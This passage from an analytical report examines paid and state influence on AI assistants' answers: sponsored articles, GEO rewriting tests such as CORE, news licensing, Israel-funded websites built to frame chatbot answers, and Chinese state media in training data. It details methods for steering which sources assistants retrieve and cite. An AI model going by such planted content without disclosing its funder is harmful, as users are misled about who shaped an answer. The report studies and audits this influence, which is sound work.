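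However, Amram did not test commercial instructions, and a tester has to guess the hidden instruction before the method can compare it with an alternative. The scores also measure how well the method separates two groups whose origins Amram already knew. Someone investigating a single assistant would still need to know how its ordinary answers usually score.

### The access an auditor would need

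The company running an assistant can directly compare its answers with and without the paid influence, but the difficulty depends on where the influence enters. The company can delete a line from a system prompt in seconds, or rank web pages again without a sponsor's bonus. To test influence through training, it would need a version of the model from before the paid training, or would have to train another without the paid material, which could be very expensive. Senator Markey's concern about payments for training is therefore the hardest to settle by experiment.

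NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit ChatGPT for subtle changes without access to its training data or fine-tuning processes. That access would help, but reading the data would not show how much a paid document had changed the answers. An independent auditor would also need:

- **Paired test access:** two versions of the assistant that differ only in the payment or instruction, with the same model version and user history, and permission to ask thousands of questions.
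- **Logs:** the system prompt, retrieved pages and their ranking scores, sponsored text, stored memories and calls to outside services for each test answer.
- **Commercial records:** the company's contracts, so that the auditor knows which influences to switch off.

The ranking scores matter because a payment could change which pages the assistant retrieves without changing the rest of the system. Outside auditors usually cannot see these scores, according to Qiu and Mei. Wu and Bao propose that systems mark sponsored text when it enters the model and record which sources contributed to each part of the answer. An auditor could then remove the sponsored text, keep the other pages the same and run the question again. Because answers vary by chance, the auditor would need to repeat this many times.

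Paired access would let an auditor directly test OpenAI's statement that advertisements "don't change ChatGPT answers". The auditor should choose the questions, since a company could otherwise pick subjects that interest no advertiser. Payments from publishers or software companies would need separate tests, because switching off the advertising system would leave those payment agreements in place.

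### Who benefits and who paid

Even a perfect comparison identifies only the product that gained. A shop that sells the mattress, rather than its maker, may have paid for the extra recommendations. Framing makes the beneficiary harder to identify, because an answer that emphasises the advantages of electric cars could help every company that makes them. Qiu and Mei expect trade associations to be natural buyers of this kind of influence.

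Tracing sources can supply the missing names, as when the Washington Post found Philip Morris behind the watchdog group. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) applied this method in *Ads for Agents* to services that AI assistants consult through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an assistant to call outside tools. The model reads the results from these services before it writes an answer.

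The researchers examined 101,363 openly accessible servers and found 226 that returned advertisements. Many of the links contained affiliate codes, which identify who earns the commission on a sale, or passed through the operator's own website before reaching the shop. The researchers used these and other traces to attribute 54% of 5,163 distinct advertisements to the server's operator, but they could not determine who had inserted another 42%. Only 9.3% of the advertisements in the wider sample were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

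A commission does not show that money changed the results. One operator, wem3.ai, added affiliate links to products that its search might have returned anyway. Pouryousef and colleagues did not verify that anyone had been paid, and they did not click the links, to avoid charging the advertisers. They examined only the results that the servers returned, so they do not know how often a model passed an advertisement, or its label, on to a user.

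## Brand publicity and licensed news among chatbots' sources

A brand can pay for articles on websites that an assistant is likely to retrieve, rather than paying the company that runs the assistant, and hope that some of their content reaches the user. These articles are the closest commercial counterpart to the press release. Developers also pay publishers to license their journalism, and those payments could affect which outlets an assistant cites.

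### From a brand's budget to an answer

Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* reported in April 2026 that chatbots were leading big brands to seek more mentions on other organisations' websites. This benefited Stacker, a startup that distributes sponsored content from brands such as DoorDash, Unilever and Redfin to thousands of publishers. Its co-founder, Noah Greenberg, said that until the summer of 2025 most brands came to Stacker for readers or for links from news sites. Then data began to show that AI platforms favoured third-party content. Stacker's annual recurring revenue grew from about $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million by March 2026.

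Other companies buy publishers. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, bought Futurepedia and its 17 YouTube channels on AI and education. OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN, reportedly for "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. According to Axios, TBPN will keep its editorial independence. But if ChatGPT cites the show when answering a question about OpenAI, OpenAI will own both the source and the chatbot citing it.

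Suppose a mattress brand pays a distributor to place an article that advises readers with back pain to replace any mattress more than eight years old and mentions the brand's latest model. A local newspaper publishes the article, and an assistant later retrieves the page for a user who asks about back pain. The article's "sponsored" label can disappear at several stages of this process.

| Stage | What happens | How the user can lose sight of the funder |
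|---|---|---|
| Payment | The brand pays for the article and its distribution | The contract names the brand, but it is private |
| Publication | The newspaper puts the article on its website | The newspaper omits the label or prints it where few people look |
| Retrieval | The assistant fetches the page | The software keeps only the passages that match the question, or the label is part of a picture that it does not read |
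| Answer | The model condenses several pages into a few sentences | The model leaves out the label |
| Link | The assistant cites the page | The link shows the newspaper's name instead of the brand's |

A user who opens the link may still find the label, provided that the newspaper included one.

The marketing agency Connective3 studied more than 3,500 links from publicity campaigns and found that AI summaries omitted 43% of brand mentions, according to Everything-PR's *PR Measurement* (2026). Connective3 did not count sponsorship labels, but a summary that omits the brand's name is unlikely to include a note about who paid. The mattress brand could still benefit if the assistant repeats the advice to replace old mattresses, because the user may then go shopping for one, even without having seen the brand's name.

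### How clearly advertorials carry their labels

An advertorial is an advertisement written to look like a news article. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how often news websites lead readers to deceptive sites. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they repeatedly visited 450 news sites from two locations in the European Union and one in the United States, and collected 186,124 links from advertisements. Their software flagged a page only if it had the typical features of an advertorial and security services rated its domain as suspicious. In a manual check, every page the software flagged was an advertorial, but the software missed about 40% of the advertorials that people had identified.

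Even this cautious method found advertisements for deceptive advertorials on 193 of the sites, including the Guardian and CNN. Viewed from any one location, slightly more than a third of the sites carried them. Health products and services were the subject of 44.5% of the advertorials.

The pages usually disclosed that they were advertising, but readers could easily miss it. A short label such as "Sponsored Content" typically appeared at the top. The fuller disclaimer, which might explain that the site's owner had a financial interest in the product, typically came 96% of the way down the page. Sixty-nine percent of the labels and disclaimers combined were in type smaller than the page's median. About 42% of the disclaimers had less contrast with their background than web accessibility guidelines require.

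Faint grey type is hard for people to read but doesn't affect software that extracts a page's text, so an assistant could pick up a disclaimer that most human readers miss. The disclaimer's position matters more than its colour, because software that takes only the opening or the most relevant passages will leave out a disclaimer at the bottom.

These advertorials were on outside websites that readers reached by clicking advertisements. Papadogiannakis and colleagues excluded paid articles that news outlets publish on their own pages, the kind the mattress brand bought, and did not test whether assistants retrieve advertorials. Their results show how advertisers who want to deceive readers treat labels. A newspaper with a reputation to protect may well do better, but not always. The researchers mention Australian news outlets that promoted gas without disclosing that the fossil fuel industry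 had sponsored the articles, so an assistant that retrieved one of those articles would have had no label to pass on.

### Writing pages for assistants

Generative engine optimisation involves both a brand's own web pages and its coverage elsewhere. A company might state facts about its products more clearly, add figures, update old pages or seek mentions in publications that assistants often cite. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* describes a survey of 1,115 communications professionals, 55% of whom said they were seeking coverage in high-authority publications to become more visible in AI answers.

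Some of this work helps readers and some of it is manipulation, but wanting to be visible is not in itself a sign of manipulation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, proposes to separate helpful changes from manipulative ones by asking whether a change is truthful, preserves the meaning, comes with disclosure and contains no hidden instructions.

The 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that gave GEO its name reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out that people often repeat this figure as if it meant a high ranking in ChatGPT. The gain was relative, so a page with 10% of the visibility in an answer would rise to 14%. It was also measured in a simulator that had already given the model five documents, so the experiment could show that rewriting a page made the model use more of it, but not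 that rewriting helped an assistant find the page on the web.

### Tests on live assistants

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, moved the test to the public web. They invented 80 brands of unusual products and published six pages for each brand, one with the original text and five rewritten with different GEO methods. The six products had the same specifications and almost the same price. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about a sixth of the time.

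The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. A method called CORE, which repeatedly revises a text in response to the rankings it receives, produced the winning page for 76.3% of the brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. A supplier that writes for assistants can therefore gain a large advantage over one selling an identical product.

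CORE had some advantage because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its losing pages before the final test. Its success rate on ChatGPT also depended on the order of the links, at 73.8% in one order and 93.8% in the reverse order. Any two of the assistants agreed on the best product for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. Claude, by contrast, received the text directly and did not visit the pages. It most often put the original first, and on average it ranked CORE's version last.

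Another method added statistics to the text. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in the rewritten descriptions and flagged all 80 that this method had produced, because the figures contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. A press release can also contain false figures, but an automatic rewriting tool may add them without anyone at the company deciding to lie.

Like the 2024 experiment, this one gave the assistants the pages to compare. There is less evidence that GEO gets a page found. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) measured 102 brands on five AI search engines and found that a brand's stature most influenced its initial visibility. A randomised trial of whether brands gain by following GEO advice was still only planned. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a companion study in which four live engines given the same prompts cited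 very few of the same sources, so a page cited by one assistant may never reach another's users.

### What citation counts include

Publicists have concluded that press coverage is often the best way to influence AI answers. Smith (2025), in *PR pros have discovered how to influence the chatbots*, reported that public relations firms had seen coverage in newspapers and trade journals, even small ones, affect chatbots' descriptions of companies far more than social media campaigns did.

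The most widely quoted figures come from Muck Rack, whose study *Generative Pulse* (2026) counted more than 25 million links in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. PR Daily's *Updated data gives new peek into what’s fueling AI search today* gives this breakdown for May 2026:

| Type of source | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Journalism | 27% |
| Corporate blogs and content | 24% |
| Encyclopedias and aggregators | 17.4% |
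| Press releases | 1.1% |
| Paid and advertorial content | 0.3% |

Press releases and paid content together made up only 1.4%, but the figures vary between editions. MediaPost's *Go To The Source* reports a 6% share for press releases in the December 2025 edition. In the October 2026 edition, which added Perplexity, journalism had a 22% share and paid content again had 0.3%, Moraru reports in *Earned Media AI Citations*.

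Muck Rack sells software that helps publicists find journalists and track how AI describes their clients, so it profits if companies believe that press coverage determines AI answers. It reports that "earned media", a category that includes government websites and academic research as well as news, accounts for 84% of citations. Dzugan and Zebian, who both work at Muck Rack, defend the category on the company's behalf in *What does ‘earned’ mean in the age of AI?* They accept that "earned" does not suit every source in the category, and say that their research does not show that media relations drives 84% of AI visibility.

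Muck Rack sorts links by type of page, which is a more serious problem for the disclosure question because publicity often reaches the public inside journalism. An article that repeats a company's press release is still a news article. In another Muck Rack survey, 86% of journalists said at least some of their work had begun with a publicist's pitch, according to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026* (2026). Cision (2026), which also sells services to publicists, found that 66% of nearly 2,000 journalists relied on publicity material for story ideas.

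Neither survey shows how much publicity ended up in print. If the Cardiff study's figure of 19% for newspapers also held for the journalism in Muck Rack's May count, articles based wholly or mainly on publicity would make up about 5% of all citations, more than three times the share of press releases and paid content combined. The Cardiff figure is from one country in 2006, so this only illustrates how much publicity the count could miss.

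The large category of corporate content has a similar weakness. Muck Rack treats a company's page as third-party content unless the question targets that company. Read literally, this rule could cover a manufacturer's own ranking of the ten best mattresses when the user asks about mattresses without naming a brand.

Muck Rack announced its May findings in a press release, and a copy appears on the website of Folsom Local News. Anyone who sorted pages by web address alone would count that copy as journalism.

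Publicity can also pass through more than one source before reaching an answer. Dzugan and Zebian examined the Wikipedia pages of 489 large American companies and found that 60% of the references were to journalism. A claim could go from a press release to a newspaper, then to Wikipedia, then into an answer that cites only Wikipedia. Dzugan and Zebian acknowledge that the final link gives an incomplete picture of where information came from.

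The counts may also change what publicists do. MediaPost reports that in late 2025 only 2% of the journalists brands pitched most were also among those AI systems cited most. Pachal (2026), in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, reports that by October 2026 publicists were tracking how often assistants cited particular reporters, and that specialists scored well. The reporters assistants cite most can therefore expect more ready-made material from publicists. If they use it, citations of their work will become a less reliable sign of independent reporting.

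### Shopping agents and the "Sponsored" tag

A supplier has a further reason to avoid a label if software that reads it is then less likely to choose the product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, using a mock online shop filled with real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. In each trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash saw eight products and bought one.

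The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". The agents were less likely to choose a product with the "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose one that the shop appeared to endorse.

Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite product descriptions to attract the shopping agents. This raised the products' market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. A seller could therefore gain from optimising its descriptions but lose from disclosing that it had paid for promotion.

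The sponsored products in this experiment were as good as the others, so an agent that passed over them for being sponsored was not protecting its user from worse products. People were more tolerant of sponsorship in the bookshop experiment, where most customers chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

These models are now old, and updates can change their behaviour. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its tendency to choose products at the bottom of the page. The agents were also choosing from a shop's listings, not summarising articles, so the experiment does not show that assistants avoid sponsored articles. Muck Rack's figure of 0.3% for paid content could reflect such avoidance, but it could also mean that labelled articles are rare or that paid articles often go unlabelled.

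### When the developer pays the publisher

Under a news licence, the developer pays the publisher. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists agreements between OpenAI and the Financial Times, Le Monde, News Corp, Hearst and others, and one between Amazon and the New York Times. According to Press Gazette, the Guardian's agreement with OpenAI gives the publisher payment, credit in ChatGPT for short summaries and extracts, and the use of OpenAI's technology.

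Licensing news is close to the reverse of an information subsidy, since the developer pays for material instead of receiving it cheaply. But a licence could still influence answers. If the fee is fixed, citing a licensed article once more costs the developer nothing, while using an unlicensed one may carry a legal risk. A publisher could also negotiate for prominent placement. Users would then receive more of the licensed outlet's journalism for reasons unrelated to its quality.

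*Revealed* (2026), by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, describes an experiment on which outlets AI assistants cite. The experiment used 100 news questions and four AI services, and produced more than 2,500 links. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) adds each leading outlet's share of the links to news publishers.

| Service | Most-cited outlet | Answers citing it | Share of news links |
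|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

ChatGPT cited the Telegraph in 4% of its answers and the Sun in 1%. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC. IPPR concludes that AI companies "pay for and prioritise some outlets", and the Guardian's lead in ChatGPT's citations is consistent with that.

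### Whether contracts cause the preference

The same results give reason to doubt that the Guardian's contract with OpenAI explains its lead on ChatGPT. The Guardian also led on Gemini, where it had a larger share of the news links than on ChatGPT. The contract cannot explain what Gemini, a Google product, cites. Something else, such as the Guardian's many free articles, might explain its lead on both.

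A licence did not guarantee prominence either. The Sun, a News Corp newspaper, appeared in no more than 1% of ChatGPT's answers despite OpenAI's agreement with News Corp. Reddit, which is not a news outlet, had a licence reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million. Its share of ChatGPT's citations still fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026 (Klonick and DiResta, 2026, *Invisible Source Skew*), and no one outside OpenAI knows why.

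An outlet could also come first without a contract. The BBC did so on Perplexity, although it blocks the company's software and had threatened to sue it. Tobitt reports that Perplexity says it respects such blocks but works with outside firms that also collect pages. The BBC's place in Google's AI Overviews is easier to explain, because publishers could not then opt out of AI Overviews without harming their position in ordinary search. They could opt out of Gemini, where the BBC did not appear.

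Access therefore explains part of the pattern. A contract can let an assistant use articles that the publisher would otherwise block, and the assistant will then cite the publisher more often even if it ranks the available articles impartially. A developer might instead rank a licensed article above an equally good unlicensed one. Both would raise the publisher's citation count, but only the second is favouritism, and IPPR's counts cannot distinguish them.

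The experiment also used only 100 questions, so the 95% margin of error on the Guardian's 58% is about ten percentage points either way. IPPR collected the answers in October and November 2025, and its report *AI's got news for you* (2026) warns that the choice of sources can change overnight.

In an earlier audit, *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics. GPT-4o-Mini returned nearly as many results as Google News but drew them from 127 websites, compared with 291 for Google News. The audit did not examine contracts, and it does not establish whether payments, search technology or training caused this concentration on fewer outlets.

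Comparing outlets' prominence before and after a contract began would give better evidence, especially if licensed outlets became more prominent on the developer's own assistant but not on its rivals'. Even then, the contract might have had this effect by removing a block on the assistant's access to their articles. To measure favouritism, the developer would have to rank the same articles with and without any preference for licensed publishers. IPPR's evidence that licences and prominence sometimes go together justifies asking for that test.

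### The case for licences, and what users can see

Publishers want payment because assistants can answer from their reporting without sending them readers. IPPR says that Google users are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an AI Overview appears, and that publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic over three years. The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, argues that fair payment keeps reliable journalism available to AI companies.

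A licence gives developers current articles and permission to quote them. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that OpenAI, in its reply to IPPR, said it supports quality journalism through its partnerships and respects the BBC's decision to stay out. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and links to them. Even if both sides are right about the benefits, smaller publishers can lose out, because a developer is less likely to negotiate with a local newspaper. IPPR recommends collective licensing so that local newspapers can bargain together.

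The framework's five questions give different results for the sponsored mattress article and for licensed news.

| Question | Sponsored article | Licensed news |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied or paid? | The brand, often through a distributor | The publisher supplies the articles and the developer pays |
| Whose costs fell? | The newspaper's, if it receives the article free, and the user's | The user's; the developer pays for the material |
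| Where was the disclosure? | On the newspaper's page, if anywhere | Often in the companies' announcements |
| Did it reach the reader? | Only if the assistant repeats it or the user opens the link and notices it | Not unless the assistant mentions the contract |
| Could an outsider find the influence? | Often the source, but not its effect on the answer | Often the contract, but not any preference it caused |

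An outsider can trace the sponsored article much as campaigners traced video news releases. A distributor sends the same text to many publishers, so a search for one distinctive sentence may turn up other copies, and one of them may name the brand. This search is still possible when the assistant paraphrases the article, as long as its answer links to a page with the original wording. If the answer has no link, or links to a Wikipedia page that relies on the article, the search is much harder.

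For licensed news, IPPR proposes standard "nutrition labels" that would tell users where an answer came from and how the assistant selected its sources. A label could mention a licence, but to report whether the licence had moved an article up the ranking, the developer would first have to compare rankings with and without the licence and publish the result.

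## Israeli-funded websites written for chatbots

US law makes a foreign government's publicity contract with an American firm public, whereas a brand can keep its contract for a sponsored mattress article private. Clock Tower X, an American firm, has told the US Department of Justice that it works for Israel and builds websites to affect chatbots' answers. The websites also name Israel as the client. Because anyone can find out who paid, the case tests whether assistants tell their users.

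### The contract

Clock Tower X is run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign until Trump replaced him. According to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), Parscale began the work on 18 September 2025 and registered the firm under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The 1938 law covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client. His direct client was the media company Havas, which was working for Israel's foreign ministry through Lapam, the government's advertising agency.

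The contract describes a national campaign against antisemitism, and most of it concerns ordinary digital publicity. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists a monthly quota of at least 100 videos, graphics and other items, 5,000 variations on them and 50 million paid views.

Clock Tower X also agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The word "framing" suggests that Israel wanted to influence how chatbots present a subject, not only which websites they cite. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy, reports that the firm was to use Market Brew's software to raise the ranking of "relevant narratives".

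### From $6 million to $46.5 million

News reports have valued the contract at $6 million, $9 million and $46.5 million. The figures come from different stages of the work.

| Filing | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million | Four monthly payments of $1.5 million, to the end of December |
| December 2025 | $9 million | $6 million for the firm and a $3 million advertising budget |
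| May 2026 | Over $15 million | Money the firm had received from Havas |
| June 2026 | $31.5 million | Seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October |

Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* describes the December filing as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. But The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) found that the firm had reported receiving more than $15 million by May. The December agreement may therefore have added $9 million to the original $6 million instead of raising the total to $9 million.

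The seven later payments appear in a 2 June agreement that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 7 June. Adding them to the $15 million gives $46.5 million, the figure in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*. This total combines several agreements and includes money that was not yet due when Drop Site published the figure in July. It would also count a payment twice if the $15 million already included money for April.

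Much of the money from what Drop Site calls a contract to influence chatbots went to other work. Of the first $15 million, Clock Tower X paid $6 million to SparkFire, a company whose AI system exchanges text messages with Americans, and just under $5 million to a firm that handled media placement, polling and advertising. The June agreement labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising". None of these figures is a separate price for the websites.

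### What FARA requires

FARA requires disclosure both on the material and in a public register. An agent that distributes material for a foreign client must include a conspicuous statement that names the agent and the client and says that the Department of Justice has more information. Clock Tower X states on its websites that it distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel".

Readers could disagree about how conspicuous this line is. On a page from the website Allyvia that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, it appears below the copyright notice. *Feeding You Fiction* (Clock Tower X, 2025), a four-page printout of another of the websites, has it at the end of the last page.

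The U.S. Department of Justice register contains much more detail. Agents must file their contracts and report their activities, income and spending every six months. They must also file copies of what they distribute, normally within 48 hours. Anyone can read the documents online. The register lists 38 filings of publicity material from Clock Tower X between 29 May and 2 August 2026.

FARA's duties fall on the agent. The law has no rule for an assistant that retrieves an agent's web page, whereas section 317 of the Communications Act binds the station that airs a film. Clock Tower X must label Allyvia, but Perplexity and OpenAI need not repeat the label because they are not working for Israel.

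### Pages that answer a user's question

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* counted 11 websites, most with names that suggest independent organisations. Allyvia carries arguments that the alliance with Israel benefits Americans. Justorium covers law, Econora covers trade, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Shaw's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, the network published articles saying Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes.

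Some pages address a question a user might type. One that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June discusses the meaning of "open-air prison," a phrase critics of Israel apply to Gaza, and explains why people debate it. Others contain many figures. According to an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2025) filed in December, Israel bought $14.8 billion of American goods in 2024 and spends most of its US military aid on American-made equipment.

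Drop Site reports that most of the websites average only a few hundred visitors a month, and concludes that Clock Tower X wrote them mainly for software.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* describes how the team designed the websites. Market Brew, in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform and tested whether it drew on the websites' content. The team concluded that AI platforms are most likely to use well-organised information with solid sources and a factual tone. Commercial GEO relies on much the same qualities, which also help human readers. But a page can have all these qualities and still omit evidence against its client, which is the kind of influence Gandy's theory describes.

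### What reporters found when they asked

Three news organisations tested whether assistants used the websites. The Washington Examiner ran its tests soon after the war with Iran began, Axios in the spring, and Drop Site in July. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), an article strongly critical of Israel, adds details of Drop Site's tests.

| Tester | Assistants | What the tester asked | Result |
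|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Prompts meant to produce a citation | No citations of the websites |
| Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, in wording from one of the websites | No citations of the websites |
| Drop Site | Perplexity | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the US | "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source |
| Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini | About the benefits of technological cooperation | All three used the websites |
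| Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | For the latest news from Paxpoint, one of the websites | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli link; Perplexity and Copilot did not |

The results are compatible because the testers asked different assistants different questions, months apart. Drop Site showed that assistants can retrieve and cite the websites, but a few queries are not enough to measure how often they do. If ChatGPT cited the network in a quarter of its answers about Israel, a single search like Axios' would find no citation of it 75% of the time, and ten searches would all find none about 6% of the time. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the websites but declined to publish its data.

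Drop Site's question about military cooperation was also unusually favourable to Allyvia, because it asked about the benefits that the website exists to promote. Someone who asked about the history of American military aid might get quite different sources.

A citation also does not show that a website changed the answer. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, since many American politicians and think tanks hold the same view. NoonPost points out that a tester would have to compare answers with the website available and with it blocked to measure the effect. Drop Site also found 912 copies of pages from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for training data, but a copy in the archive does not prove that any model learned from it.

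The Paxpoint test is the most relevant to disclosure, but it was easy. A user who asks for news from Paxpoint has already named the website, so the assistant has good reason to visit it and describe who runs it. In an ordinary answer about peace in the Middle East, Paxpoint might supply one sentence out of 20, and the assistant might never read the footer. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore omit the funding from ordinary answers even though they mentioned it here. The failures of Perplexity and Copilot are more worrying because they omitted the funding even when the question was about the website itself.

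### A second Israeli-funded publisher

ChatGPT has also cited pages from a separate project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes it as a think tank that the advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli money. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), the institute published 124 reports in nine days, and AI wrote most of their text. NoonPost reports that when Politico asked neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli army and antisemitism, ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited Hanover.

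Piro's filings also disclose its client. The Jerusalem Post describes a $100,000 work order of 20 July for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" on behalf of Israel's foreign ministry. A funding page on Hanover's website names Piro, Havas and Lapam. Hanover says there that the funder does not choose topics or approve findings, and that it has stopped calling itself independent. An assistant that fetches only a Hanover report will not retrieve these disclosures unless the report repeats them.

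### Parscale's defence and the critics

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that its reporters "didn't 'uncover' anything", because his filings already disclosed the websites. He denied that the work was a foreign influence campaign and said he was correcting false claims by Iran. He called making sure that AI systems have accurate information "ethical and critical".

He is right that the work is not secret. The Examiner could list the websites and describe the contract because Clock Tower X had filed the documents, whereas the Washington Post had to discover for itself that Philip Morris was behind the watchdog group. The Examiner also notes that some people who work for foreign governments never register.

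Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, defends the work differently. He told Axios that no one can persuade an AI system directly, and that the work is "less about changing the conversation" than about making facts "eligible to be part of it". This describes retrieval fairly, since a website cannot force an assistant to use it. But the work can also be what Israel's contract asks for, "framing results", because deciding which facts are easy to retrieve is a way of framing an answer.

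Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, told the Examiner that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. He considers it part of a "massive lobbying blitz". Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis say that the campaign is working, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, an extract from the Drop Site article. The tests support this only in the sense that some assistants cite the websites. They do not show that the answers or users' opinions have changed.

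The Intercept's criticism applies most directly to Parscale's claim to transparency. A chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the link to one of his websites and scroll to the bottom to learn of Israel's role. Assistants that show links automatically remove the first step, but the user must still suspect that an unfamiliar name such as Allyvia is worth checking.

### Whether the disclosure reached the user

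The framework's first question has a clear answer for Perplexity's reply about military cooperation. Israel paid for the material through Havas, and Clock Tower X supplied it. The free article saved Perplexity little, but it spared the user the work of comparing arguments for and against cooperation.

Clock Tower X disclosed the funding on the website and in the register. Unless Perplexity repeated the disclosure, the user could learn of the funding only by leaving the answer. An outsider could identify the funder within minutes by opening the link, without needing a leak or an original film for comparison. It would be much harder to find out whether Allyvia had altered the answer.

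An assistant could carry the disclosure forward in four steps:

1. When it fetches a page, it looks for a statement of funding before discarding the footer. Software that prepares web pages for a model often removes footers as clutter, along with menus and copyright notices.
2. It attaches the statement to every passage it takes from the page, however far the passage is from the label.
3. It names the funder in the sentence that uses the passage, for example by writing "according to Allyvia, a website that the Israeli government pays for".
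4. It keeps those words when it shortens the answer or returns to the same facts later in the conversation.

The disclosed name must also mean something to the user. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* reports that the conservative news site The Daily Caller sold advertising space to another of Israel's contractors without realising who the client was. The paperwork listed the buyer as Lapam, a name the site's representative did not recognise. If an assistant credited a claim to "Clock Tower X", most users would not know who the client was either.

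Developers could also use the register to compile a list of websites from the filings of every government's agents. They could then attach the funder's name whenever an assistant retrieves a listed site, even if the assistant misses the footer. This would take some work, because many of the filings are printouts of web pages. The list would also omit agents who had failed to register, governments that publish from abroad without an American agent, and any newspaper that repeated Allyvia's figures.

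Naming the funder of such a website lets users read its argument and decide how much to discount it. A developer might prefer to stop its chatbot from citing these websites. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make them less likely in future. That is reasonable for a website that publishes falsehoods, but removing every government-funded page would hide Israel's case for the alliance along with the propaganda, and a user who asks about the alliance may want to know that case.

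The Paxpoint test suggests that at least three assistants can find the label when they look closely at a website. To learn whether they tell users about it in normal use, a tester could ask several hundred questions like those the network's pages address, without naming any website, and count how many of the answers that cite the network also mention Israel's funding.

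## Chinese state media in training data

A user who sees a link to Allyvia in an answer can open the page and find Israel's name in the footer, but text that a model learned from during training leaves no link. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, a little for each passage, and keeps no record in them of which passage caused which change. The model may later repeat an argument from a government newspaper without a link or label to identify the source. The Princeton sociologist Brandon Stewart says language models "separate the message from the messenger" (Princeton SPIA, *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs*, 2026).

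Stewart worked on *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Nature published in May. Five of its six studies are about China, and they concern what the researchers call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripted or selected.

### Tracing state news in a training set

The researchers began with two collections of original texts. The first held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

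AI companies do not publish their training data, so the team searched CulturaX, an open training set built from the Common Crawl archive. It contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each document, software listed every sequence of five consecutive words and compared the list with those of the state articles. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity score is:

shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

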